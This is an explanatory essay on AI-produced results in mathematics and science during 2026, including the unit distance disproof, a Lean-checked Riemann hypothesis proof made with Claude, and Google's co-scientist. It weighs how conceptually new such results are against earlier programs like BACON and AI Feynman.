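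Erdős conjectured that this decline occurs in every arrangement, so that the number of unit distances is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Most specialists believed him. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit distances. The model produced the argument in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to improve the exposition. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), two OpenAI mathematicians checked the proof, and the paper lists no human authors.

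### Keeping the primes and enlarging the number system

Nine mathematicians soon published a shorter version of the proof with comments. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains that Erdős kept one number system and added primes, whereas the new construction keeps a few primes and uses larger and larger number systems. These are made by adding further roots, such as $\sqrt{5}$ and $\sqrt{13}$, to the original system.

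The prime 101 breaks into one pair of factors in the original system, $10+i$ and $10-i$, but into *f* pairs in a suitable larger system, and *f* grows with the system. This single prime then gives $2^f$ ways to choose one factor from each pair, or 1,024 when *f* is 10.

In the larger systems these factors are usually Kummer's ideals and not actual numbers. The choices fall into a limited number of classes, and the ratio of two choices in the same class does correspond to an actual number. If there are 8 classes, at least 128 of the 1,024 choices must share one. Each of these gives a number, and dividing that number by its mirror image, in which −*i* replaces *i*, gives a step of length exactly 1. In the original system, for example,

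$$\frac{2+i}{2-i} = \frac{3+4i}{5}$$

and $(3/5)^2+(4/5)^2=1$.

Numbers from a large system crowd together in the plane. The construction therefore uses *f* different ways of plotting the system and keeps only the numbers that stay within a fixed distance of the centre in all of them. It then plots the survivors in just one way. For some fixed *A* and *B*, with *B* larger than *A*,

$$\text{points} \le A^f, \qquad 2 \times \text{unit distances} \ge B^f$$

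As *f* grows, the number of unit distances is therefore at least about $n^{\ln B/\ln A}$, and the exponent is above 1 and doesn't decline. If *A* were 1,000 and *B* were 1,100, the exponent would be 1.014.

This would fail if the number of classes or the spacing between the numbers grew too quickly. But in 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build endless sequences of number systems in which neither grows too quickly. Using one such sequence and the prime 101, Alon and colleagues obtained a power of about $1 + 6\times10^{-38}$. Will Sawin, one of the nine, then raised it to 1.014114, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026). The best proven upper limit is still $n^{4/3}$, from 1984.

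### How much of the idea was new

The construction combines several known ideas. Mathematicians had already used sequences of the Golod–Shafarevich type to build error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes. According to Alon and colleagues, the new step was to let the number system grow without limit in this problem.

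Jeannot's statement that nobody had thought to apply these tools here isn't quite right. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample in number systems of limited size. He had also considered letting the size grow, but found it intimidating because it is hard to keep any intuition about what happens. Sawin adds that any single larger system, used in the natural way, gives exactly Erdős's original bound, so there was no hint that changing the system would help.

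Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says a person would have needed a lot of time, a serious wish to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, faith in larger number systems, and knowledge of the relevant theory to find the proof. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group like the nine would have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to ask. By both accounts, the model contributed breadth and persistence more than a conceptual leap.

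Arul Shankar rates the model's originality higher and considers it capable of "original ingenious ideas". He notes that most of its recorded reasoning tries to build a counterexample, although almost every expert believed that none existed. Wolf had complained that models don't question what everyone believes, and this one did. But this belief was unusually easy to doubt, because anyone who meets a conjecture knows that it might be false, whereas the assumption about simultaneity that Einstein dropped was not labelled as a conjecture.

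The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints amount to *k* yes-or-no answers and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

because someone without the hints could try every sequence of answers. Ten answers make 1,024 sequences, and thirty make over a billion. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs only a few hints, such as "look for a counterexample". He thinks that the proof by which Larry Guth and Nets Katz nearly settled a related problem of Erdős's would need many more, because it brought several unexpected tools into geometry, and these went on to solve other problems. Bloom likewise finds that the new construction adds no powerful geometric tools, though it shows that number theory has more to contribute to geometry than people had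 suspected.

A short hint can be disruptive. Lorentz could probably have reached special relativity from the one-sentence hint "Stop assuming that all observers agree about which distant events are simultaneous." Gowers partly allows for this by counting a surprising hint as longer than it is, but how surprising a hint is depends on what experts believe at the time.

### What Alpöge steered and what Claude supplied

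Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the function

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

extended to complex numbers *s*. Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero of this function has real part ½. This limits how unevenly the primes can be spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628, so the error is 130. If the hypothesis holds, the error for numbers up to *x* is always below $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x/(8\pi)$ once *x* exceeds 2,657. For a million that is 550.

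In the summer of 2026 Anthropic asked a research version of its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it moved on to a related question and raised the share of zeros proven to have real part ½ from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to TechSpot, 60 copies of Claude worked on the problem, and 650 ideas failed. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product. Claude's change of question is interesting, but mathematicians had already been working on the new question for decades. The Oxford number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed a new idea and that Claude's paper seemed to provide one.

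Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with an argument that OpenAI had published. That argument adapts a technique of the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov.

In 1969 Stepanov used this technique to reprove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. To limit how many points a curve has, he constructed a polynomial that is zero at each of them with high multiplicity, as $(x-1)^{10}$ is at $x=1$. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if *N* points each have multiplicity *M*,

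$$N M \le d$$

A nonzero polynomial of degree 1,000 can have at most 100 roots of multiplicity 10. Multiplicity depends on derivatives, though, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two quite different arguments from a simplified version of the problem, and that he guided Claude to the right setting for doing so. He and Claude then replaced multiplicity with theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain imitates one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested that, for a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain should have $\sqrt{X}$ links, which is 1,000 links when *X* is a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion was the most likely to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he had little mastery of the theory that the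 last steps depended on.

The unit distance model worked alone once it had the problem, but here a specialist chose the starting ideas and the direction. The exact division of labour is uncertain because the account is Alpöge's own, he works for the company that makes Claude, and Claude compiled the timeline. It seems safe to say that the human supplied much of the early strategy and the model much of the later mathematics.

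### What readers have found in the Riemann proof

Alpöge published only Lean code, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran four checks on it, and all succeeded. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version also passed. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary, but even the short version is hard for a person to learn from.

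According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the one hard part of the proof is showing that certain sums over primes stay below about $x^{1/2}$ throughout very long ranges of *x*. The proof does this by combining the chains of theta lifts with several deep existing theories. Deducing the hypothesis from this limit uses well-understood analysis. For example, a zero with real part 0.6 would make such a sum swing up and down by about $x^{0.6}$. At $x = 10^{20}$ the swing would be around $10^{12}$ and the limit only about $10^{10}$, so the zero can't exist.

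Rubinstein has started writing a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. The 265-page second version lists the published results that the Lean code uses. It reduces the hard estimate to thirteen statements in classical language but doesn't yet prove them outright. Until someone does, readers can't easily tell which steps are new ideas and which are existing theory arranged in an unfamiliar way.

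Other readers are similarly cautious. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, ranked three results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them. He put the Riemann proof last, behind two results on the equations of fluid flow. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects further reactions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting its ideas will take years. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers the proof still too long and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

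Knowing that the hypothesis is true changes less than its fame suggests, because most mathematicians already believed it and hundreds of papers and books had worked out its consequences. Those consequences are now theorems. Any change in how mathematicians think would have to come from the proof's methods.

### Other results of 2026

| Question | Posed | Answer | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
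| Unit distances | 1946 | Erdős's conjecture is false (May) | Construction |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | False (July) | Construction |
| Does the six-dimensional sphere have a complex structure? | 1940s | Yes (August) | Existence proof |
| Can smooth fluid flow break down? | Prize problem since 2000 | Yes (September) | Construction |
| Local smoothing | 1991 | True (October) | Proof |
| Does quantum Yang–Mills theory exist? | Prize problem since 2000 | Yes (October) | Existence proof |
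| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | True (November) | Proof |
| Invariant subspace problem | By the 1950s | Not every operator has one (December) | Construction |

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, such as the one that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x+y^2, y)$. Another polynomial map undoes this one by sending $(x, y)$ to $(x-y^2, y)$. The first map's Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from its derivatives, is the constant 1. The conjecture was that whenever this determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the original. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5 in July. The counterexample sends two different points to the same place, so it is fairly easy to check. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) that the Lean check was complete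 by the time he woke up.

The fluid results depended on a strategy that people had developed. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes prize problem, which asks whether smooth fluid flow always stays smooth. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released related results at about the same time and a stronger solution in November. Tao (2026) explained that their September work extends an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which keeps adding small, rapidly varying ripples that the slower flow amplifies until it breaks down. The two announcements started an argument about credit, which De Toffoli and Duede (2026) discuss in *After Math*. Alexander Bastounis and colleagues also found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result doesn't correspond to its written proof. The theorem can still be correct, but anyone looking for the new idea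 has two different arguments to study.

In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how sharply waves can focus. People had already shown that it implies several other famous conjectures, including one about the smallest space needed to turn a needle, so the models' proof settled those as well.

Later that month, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. The other half of the prize problem, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November. Michael Douglas, David Gross and three other experts accepted the proof in November but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. Wood made a similar complaint about the unit distance paper, which did not cite closely related earlier work.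 When a person omits such a reference, colleagues assume that they found the idea independently. But a model may well have trained on the earlier paper, so missing credit can make its result look more original than it is.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem. Every square grid of complex numbers, regarded as a transformation of space, leaves at least one direction unchanged. The problem is whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space has a similar property. Claude, which is named as an author, constructed one that does not. In the twentieth century, Per Enflo and Charles Read had built such examples for other kinds of infinite-dimensional space, so the type of answer was familiar. Because the paper is so short, it should be much easier to learn from than the Riemann proof.

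Readability has been a problem elsewhere too. In August, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which means roughly that one can do calculus with complex numbers on it. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Quanta Magazine that the paper was badly written.

AI can also help check proofs. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that translated a recent proof of the cycle double cover conjecture into 5,713 lines of Lean. The conjecture is that in any network where every link lies on some loop, one can choose loops so that each link belongs to exactly two of them, as each edge of a cube belongs to exactly two faces.

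Gowers was relieved in May that the first famous result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a model finding one by trying many things without any deep insight. Several later results were also constructions. That reassurance ended after about five months, with the results on local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis, which required proofs that cover every case.

### How many problems the models tried

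Famous successes don't show how often models fail. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's October article *New Math from OpenAI*. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Other reports give 377 or 706 results, probably because they count different things. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error.

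Nine per cent is high for problems that nobody had solved, but it isn't the chance that a model will solve a typical open problem. OpenAI chose the problems, and mathematicians' lists of open problems include many that few people have seriously attempted. The model also got only one prompt per problem, so the figure doesn't show what it could do with more attempts. The manuscripts vary in reliability. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Buzzard, who noted in November that nobody had yet run the strictest checks on many of them.

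Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, observes that the best autonomous results came from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A human mathematician usually chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. A more useful measure of disruptive insight would be how often a model, without being given a problem, proposes a definition or question that specialists find worth pursuing. The October release doesn't measure this, because the model started from problems people had already written down.

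### New answers and new concepts

These results can be read in two ways. According to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, even the most autonomous AI work so far, including the unit distance proof, solves a precisely stated problem within a framework that people built, and people also decided what would count as success. The paper predates the Riemann proof, but its description still applies. Riemann posed the question in 1859, and the recognisable terms in the proof, such as theta lifts, come from existing theory.

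The other reading is that some of these problems were so hard that no one could have solved them without inventing something. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March 2026, eight months before the proof, that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure that solving one requires either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. If he was right, the proof must contain at least one of these. Alpöge's description of joining two quite different ideas fits a new connection better than a new type of mathematics, and a new connection would be combinational creativity in Boden's sense.

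People posed the questions, but that doesn't settle whether the AI results of 2026 contain new concepts, since Kummer was also working on other people's questions when he invented ideal numbers. Ideal numbers count as a new concept because mathematicians went on to use them for unrelated problems. We can look for the same kind of reuse in the 2026 results.

Other people and models have reused some of the methods. The argument that OpenAI published in October became the starting point for the Riemann proof within weeks. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) is one of several efforts to improve the unit distance construction. But Sawin found serious obstacles when he tried to apply that construction to two neighbouring problems. Each pair of factors at least doubles the number of useful choices in the unit distance problem, but in the related problem of how few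 different distances *n* points can have, the corresponding gain from a prime such as 101 is only about 1%.

No definition, theory or conjecture introduced by a language model in 2026 is known to have come into general use among mathematicians. This means little so far, since the oldest of these results is about six months old and few people understand the longest ones. Older programs offer partial precedents. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti proposed conjectures about networks, and mathematicians later proved some of them. In 2021 a neural network at DeepMind helped two mathematicians notice a pattern in knots, and the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, to express it.

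Gowers expects AI to soon become good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking questions. Tao worries instead that the form an answer takes can discourage people from doing these things. Mathematicians value the question about fluids, for example, mainly for the ideas they hope to develop while working on it. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

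Tao has since tried to use AI results to prompt new understanding instead. OpenAI's October argument ruled out Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to a more general form of Riemann's hypothesis. Later that month, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited others to explore similar arguments, with AI assistance, on a classical problem that people solved decades ago.

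## What AI has found in the natural sciences

Unlike a theorem, which a proof checker can verify, a scientific theory has to be tested against observations. Programs have been finding laws in observations for almost fifty years, and the early ones show how much of the work of discovery people can do before a program runs.

### Programs that rediscovered known laws

In 1977 the American computer scientist Pat Langley presented BACON, a program that looked for regularities in tables of measurements. He improved it over the next decade with Herbert Simon and others. Its basic rules were to calculate the ratio of two quantities if they rose together, and their product if one rose while the other fell. If the result was the same in every row, it reported a law.

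These rules were enough to recover Kepler's third law. The program received each planet's distance from the Sun, *D*, and its orbital period, *P*, both given here as multiples of Earth's.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D/P* | *D²/P* | *D³/P²* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

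A planet's distance from the Sun, *D*, and its orbital period, *P*, rise together, so the rules lead to the ratio *D/P*. That ratio falls as *D* rises, so the next step is to multiply it by *D*, which gives *D²/P*. This rises as *D/P* falls, so the rules multiply them to get *D³/P²*, which is the same for every planet.

Kepler looked for the relation between a planet's distance from the Sun and its orbital period for more than twenty years, but BACON was given a table with these variables already chosen. An astronomer in Ptolemy's tradition, who believed that the planets circled the Earth, had little reason to tabulate their distances from the Sun. The choice of variables therefore already relied on the Copernican revolution, and BACON did part of the work that came after it.

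The program could also add a quantity that wasn't in its data. When a constant changed from one object to the next, it could assign each object its own number. Suppose a spring pushes pairs of carts apart. Cart A always leaves at half the speed of cart B, and B at a third of the speed of cart C. The numbers 6, 3 and 1 fit both results, and they predict that A will leave at a sixth of the speed of C. These numbers are the carts' relative masses, although nobody had entered a mass. Finding them is closer to forming a concept than fitting a curve is. Still, the researchers had decided which properties mattered, including the carts' speeds but not their colours.

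In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark of MIT published AI Feynman, which recovered all 100 equations that they had chosen from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Earlier software found 71. Their program first trained a neural network to fit the data, then tested the fit for features that simplify the search, such as two variables that matter only through their difference. It also used units. If a pendulum's period depends only on its length in metres, its mass in kilograms and gravity in metres per second squared, the only combination that comes out in seconds is

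$$\sqrt{L/g}$$

so the program has just one number left to find. But Udrescu and Tegmark calculated the data from the equations themselves, and each table came with the right variables and their units. A program that starts from such a table can't show whether it would have thought of the variables.

### Has AI run the history of physics backwards?

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Michael Shalyt, Nathan Regev, Marin Soljačić and Ido Kaminer argue that AI has since moved away from laws altogether. They divide human physics into three stages. In the first, ancient astronomers predicted patterns without any law. For example, they knew that 19 years and 235 lunar months differ by only about two hours, so the phases of the Moon return to the same dates every 19 years. In the second, physicists found formulas that fit the data, such as Kepler's laws and Planck's radiation formula.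 In the third, they derived theories such as relativity from principles.

Shalyt and colleagues say the most visible AI work has moved away from producing formulas, as BACON and its successors did. The great recent successes are neural networks such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather, and neither gives a formula. If the trend continues, they say, AI will become extremely good at prediction but may never propose a serious theory of quantum gravity. They describe this as a rough pattern that results from what people choose to reward, not a law of AI development.

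The examples given for a shift in AI from finding laws to making predictions only partly support it. AI Feynman, which searches for formulas that fit data, appeared in 2020, the same year that AlphaFold 2 won the main contest in protein structure prediction. Neural networks were already predicting features of protein structure in 1988, so prediction started early and has mostly improved since. Physicists have had the equations of the atmosphere for more than a century, so GraphCast didn't replace a search for laws either. It learned from weather records that forecasters had reconstructed with the help of those equations, and it speeds up forecasts that people could already calculate.

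The newest examples in the paper suggest a return to formulas, including one in particle physics that a language model guessed in 2026. Jeannot distinguishes AI tools, for which people choose the problem, the data and the measure of success, from AI assistants, which receive an open problem and look for their own way to solve it. The shift towards prediction has occurred mostly among the tools, where a reward for accuracy is easy to define and, as the studies of research topics found, plentiful data attract the most work.

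The paper's other main claim holds up better. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries into three categories: new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. In the third, they put only a question mark where examples from AI would go. They put little weight on the categories, and they list the Higgs mechanism in the second even though they count it among the great leaps of modern physics. In their view, AI lacks a way of working in which a physicist starts from a principle, derives a theory from it, and only then looks for data. They doubt that the obstacle is creativity, since a large search easily produces novel ideas. The hard part is estimating which idea will be worth years of effort, and scientists rarely write down how they do that.

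Several of their remedies are meant to supply this judgement. They suggest training systems to propose questions and to pursue an unpopular idea for a long time, as Einstein did with relativity. Giving systems more time probably won't be enough, since the best agent in the LongChang rooms usually stopped exploring well before its limit. They also want systems that prefer simple, explicit theories. That preference helps in deriving a law from a table of data, but in 1913 it would have favoured Nordström's theory of gravity over Einstein's.

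Another proposal is to train one model on many kinds of physical measurement, in the hope that it will find what they have in common. Having to predict both the orbits of planets and the bending of light by gravity might push a model towards general relativity. But astronomers measured the bending only because Einstein had predicted it, so a model trained before his theory would not have had that data.

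The most promising remedy is a system imagined by Shalyt and colleagues that would propose temporary axioms, unlike a proof checker, which works from fixed ones. It would use algebra software to work out their consequences and revise the axioms whenever it found a contradiction. Some of the parts exist: physicists have software that calculates how a given theory behaves at low energies, and recent work searches for theories that could produce a given low-energy behaviour. The system would suit a case like general relativity, but it is still a plan with no results, and like any search over axioms it could miss an unstated assumption.

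### Virus heads without tails

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. The system consists of language-model agents that work together to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses for a goal that a scientist sets. Its best-known result is about how bacteria share genes.

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Many have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. José Penadés of Imperial College London studies stretches of bacterial DNA that spread by exploiting phages. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* explains that one group, called cf-PICIs, has genes for heads but none for tails. The tail largely determines which bacteria a phage can enter, so it was unclear how the same cf-PICIs could turn up in many species.

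Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues spent years finding that the heads can leave the cell without tails and pick up loose tails from the phages of other species. Each kind of tail gives access to different bacteria. When Google offered a trial of its system, the team chose a question that it had already answered by experiment, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the answer wasn't public because the team was waiting for a patent.

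Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that the AI system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that cf-PICIs take tails from diverse phages to widen their range of hosts. They assessed the system's five best hypotheses and say that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories. *Sparks of original thought*, an online discussion of the case, quotes Penadés as saying that his team had never considered one of the hypotheses and was now working on it.

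The main objection is that much of the answer had already been published. In 2023 the team published a paper showing that these elements steal tails from phages, and the system received that paper with the question. At the time, the researchers believed that an element could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. The remaining step was to realize that the tails could come from elsewhere. Penadés has said that all the pieces were already published in different places and that the system put them together.

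The objection is right about where the pieces came from, but the last step is still interesting because the system proposed an answer that didn't depend on an assumption that had held the researchers back. The system may have had a reason to doubt the assumption, or it may have overlooked it, which happened to help. A correct hypothesis is useful either way, but only a system that notices an assumption and gives a reason for dropping it is doing what Einstein did with simultaneity. One could look for evidence of this in the system's recorded reasoning, or ask it the same question many times, with and without the 2023 paper, and compare how often it finds the answer.

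The question also gave some help by pointing the system to a puzzle that deserved attention and implying that it had a solution. A single question, chosen by people who knew the answer, can't show how often the system is right. The finding is important for understanding how antibiotic resistance spreads, but it extends a mechanism the team had already named and doesn't change the concepts of microbiology.

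In a second case, the experiment came after the hypothesis. Researchers asked the co-scientist for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Drugs aimed at two of the three targets it suggested reduced the scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue. However, PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that the researchers had told it to look at epigenomic mechanisms, chemical changes that affect how active a gene is without altering the DNA. Choosing targets within that field is valuable, and Boden would probably call it exploratory.

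### The gluon formula and other results of 2026

The best-documented AI result in physics from 2026 came in February, when GPT-5.2 guessed a formula about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision's outcome from a number called an amplitude. A gluon has positive helicity if its spin points along its motion and negative helicity if its spin points against it. According to textbooks, when there are more than three gluons and exactly one has negative helicity, the amplitude is zero, at least in the simplest approximation ("tree level").

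The textbook argument relies on counting. Each of the *n* gluons contributes a polarisation vector, which describes the direction of its field. Every vector has to pair with another vector or with a momentum. When only one gluon is negative, physicists can choose a description in which any two of the vectors give zero when paired, so a nonzero term must pair every vector with a momentum. Each diagram supplies at most *n* − 2 momenta. With six gluons, there are at most four momenta for six vectors, so every term is zero.

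In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) point out a gap in the argument that these amplitudes vanish. The argument relies on a convenient description that involves dividing by a quantity that depends on the directions of the gluons. In a special alignment, which they call half-collinear, that quantity is zero, so the argument fails, and they show that the amplitude doesn't vanish.

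The researchers worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, and the last one had 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for the case in which one gluon decays into all the others, saw a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons:

$$A = \prod_{m=2}^{n-1} \frac{s_m + t_m}{2}$$

Here each $s_m$ and $t_m$ is the sign, +1 or −1, of a quantity calculated from the gluons' momenta, so every factor is 1, 0 or −1, and so is the whole product. With five gluons there are three factors. If the two signs agree in every factor, the product is 1 or −1, and otherwise it is 0. An internal OpenAI model reached the same formula and proved it after about 12 hours, and the researchers then spent a week checking the work.

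Alex Lupsasca, one of the physicists, works at OpenAI, and in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) he calls this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by AI. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, credits the physicists with the main insight, which was where to look. Both companies have an interest in the matter, but the evidence better supports Anthropic's description. Guevara and colleagues cite earlier hints by the physicist Edward Witten. Andrew Strominger of Harvard told the Gazette that he and two colleagues already suspected the amplitudes existed and were stuck on simplifying them. He picked the problem partly because they understood it well enough to state it clearly. ChatGPT had failed at the same task the previous spring.

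A simple formula can still lead to a new concept later. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor published a one-line formula for another family of gluon amplitudes, and physicists' attempts to explain its simplicity produced several new ways of describing particle collisions. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study has this history in mind when he welcomes the new formula in OpenAI's announcement, adding that he has long thought computers might be able to automate the search for simple formulas. The new amplitudes may also help with an old puzzle about a restricted version of the gluon theory. Its classical solutions and its tree diagrams should contain the same information, but the set of solutions is rich, while the diagrams seemed to add up to almost nothing.

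So far the result looks like a correction to a textbook statement. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (Miller, 2026), a long review from August, still lists these amplitudes as zero in its overview and mentions the exception in a footnote. Miller is a physicist who is writing a paper with Guevara. In March, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), by the same five authors, extended the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. With five gravitons, 44 terms simplify to a product of three factors in one region.

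The researchers checked the formula mathematically against the accepted theory, without experiments. In real spacetime, gluons that satisfied the half-collinear condition would all be moving in the same direction, so the new amplitudes need complex-valued momenta or a hypothetical spacetime with two dimensions of time. The formula is a discovery about what the accepted theory implies, and it can't show whether a language model could find out that the theory is wrong.

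Two other recent results also stay within existing concepts. Jimenez and colleagues report that their system Denario found, on its own, the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity stable, though people had supplied the theories and the question. In biology, researchers used generative AI to design thousands of variants of one phage, partly because doctors hope to use phages against bacteria that resist antibiotics. The work appeared in *Science*, and the Science Media Centre in New Zealand collected expert comments on it. The concept of treating infections with phages already existed, and the AI supplied candidates.

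### Why science may lag behind mathematics

The most obvious reason is the time it takes to check a hypothesis. A computer can check 1,000 formal proofs in a day or so, but if a model produces 1,000 plausible hypotheses that each need six months in the laboratory, a team that can run ten experiments at a time would need 50 years to test them all. Jimenez and colleagues call physical experiments the rate-limiting step in some fields, though they expect AI to help by reconciling old results and improving the design of the next experiment. Gottweis and colleagues note that an AI hypothesis can take decades to validate, so they tested their system on a question whose answer they already had. The same delay limits reinforcement learning, because a model can attempt millions of proofs and learn whether each is correct, but no laboratory can return results that fast.

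Anomalies are also harder to find than unsolved conjectures. Mathematicians keep lists of open problems, whereas a scientific anomaly often starts as an odd reading in one laboratory that researchers tend to leave out of their papers. A model that learns from papers therefore mostly encounters anomalies that somebody already thought worth reporting. An agent with its own instruments might detect others, which is a reason to expect more from automated laboratories than from better reading of published work.

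The well-known problems in fundamental physics are hard for a different reason, which is a lack of data. Two ways of measuring how fast the universe expands give about 67 and 73 kilometres per second per megaparsec (3.3 million light years). Physicists have proposed many explanations but lack the data to choose among them, so more proposals from a machine would add little. There is hardly any data on quantum gravity, because its effects should become strong at about 10<sup>15</sup> times the energy of collisions in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator.

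Simple revolutions may also have become rare for everyone, though Shalyt and colleagues think it is too early to conclude this. Even without a decline, we should not expect many examples yet. Suppose that physics changes its basic concepts about once every 30 years, and that language models have been able to do research-level physics for two years. If the models were as productive as all physicists together, the chance that they would have produced at least one such change by now would be

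$$1 - e^{-2/30} \approx 6\%$$

AI has not revolutionized physics, but this is only weak evidence that it can't. Its successes so far have all been of a more ordinary kind, and they are also weak evidence about whether it can.

Some fields may have no simple theory to find. Physicists have often been able to study one scale at a time, as when astronomers calculate the Moon's orbit without knowing anything about atoms. Shalyt and colleagues point out that the scales can't be separated this way for the electrons in many materials, or in much of chemistry and biology. In such fields, an accurate prediction without an explanation may be the best anyone can get. Nobody knows whether protein folding is one of them. If it is, AlphaFold's lack of a formula isn't a flaw in the program, and a better AI wouldn't find one either.
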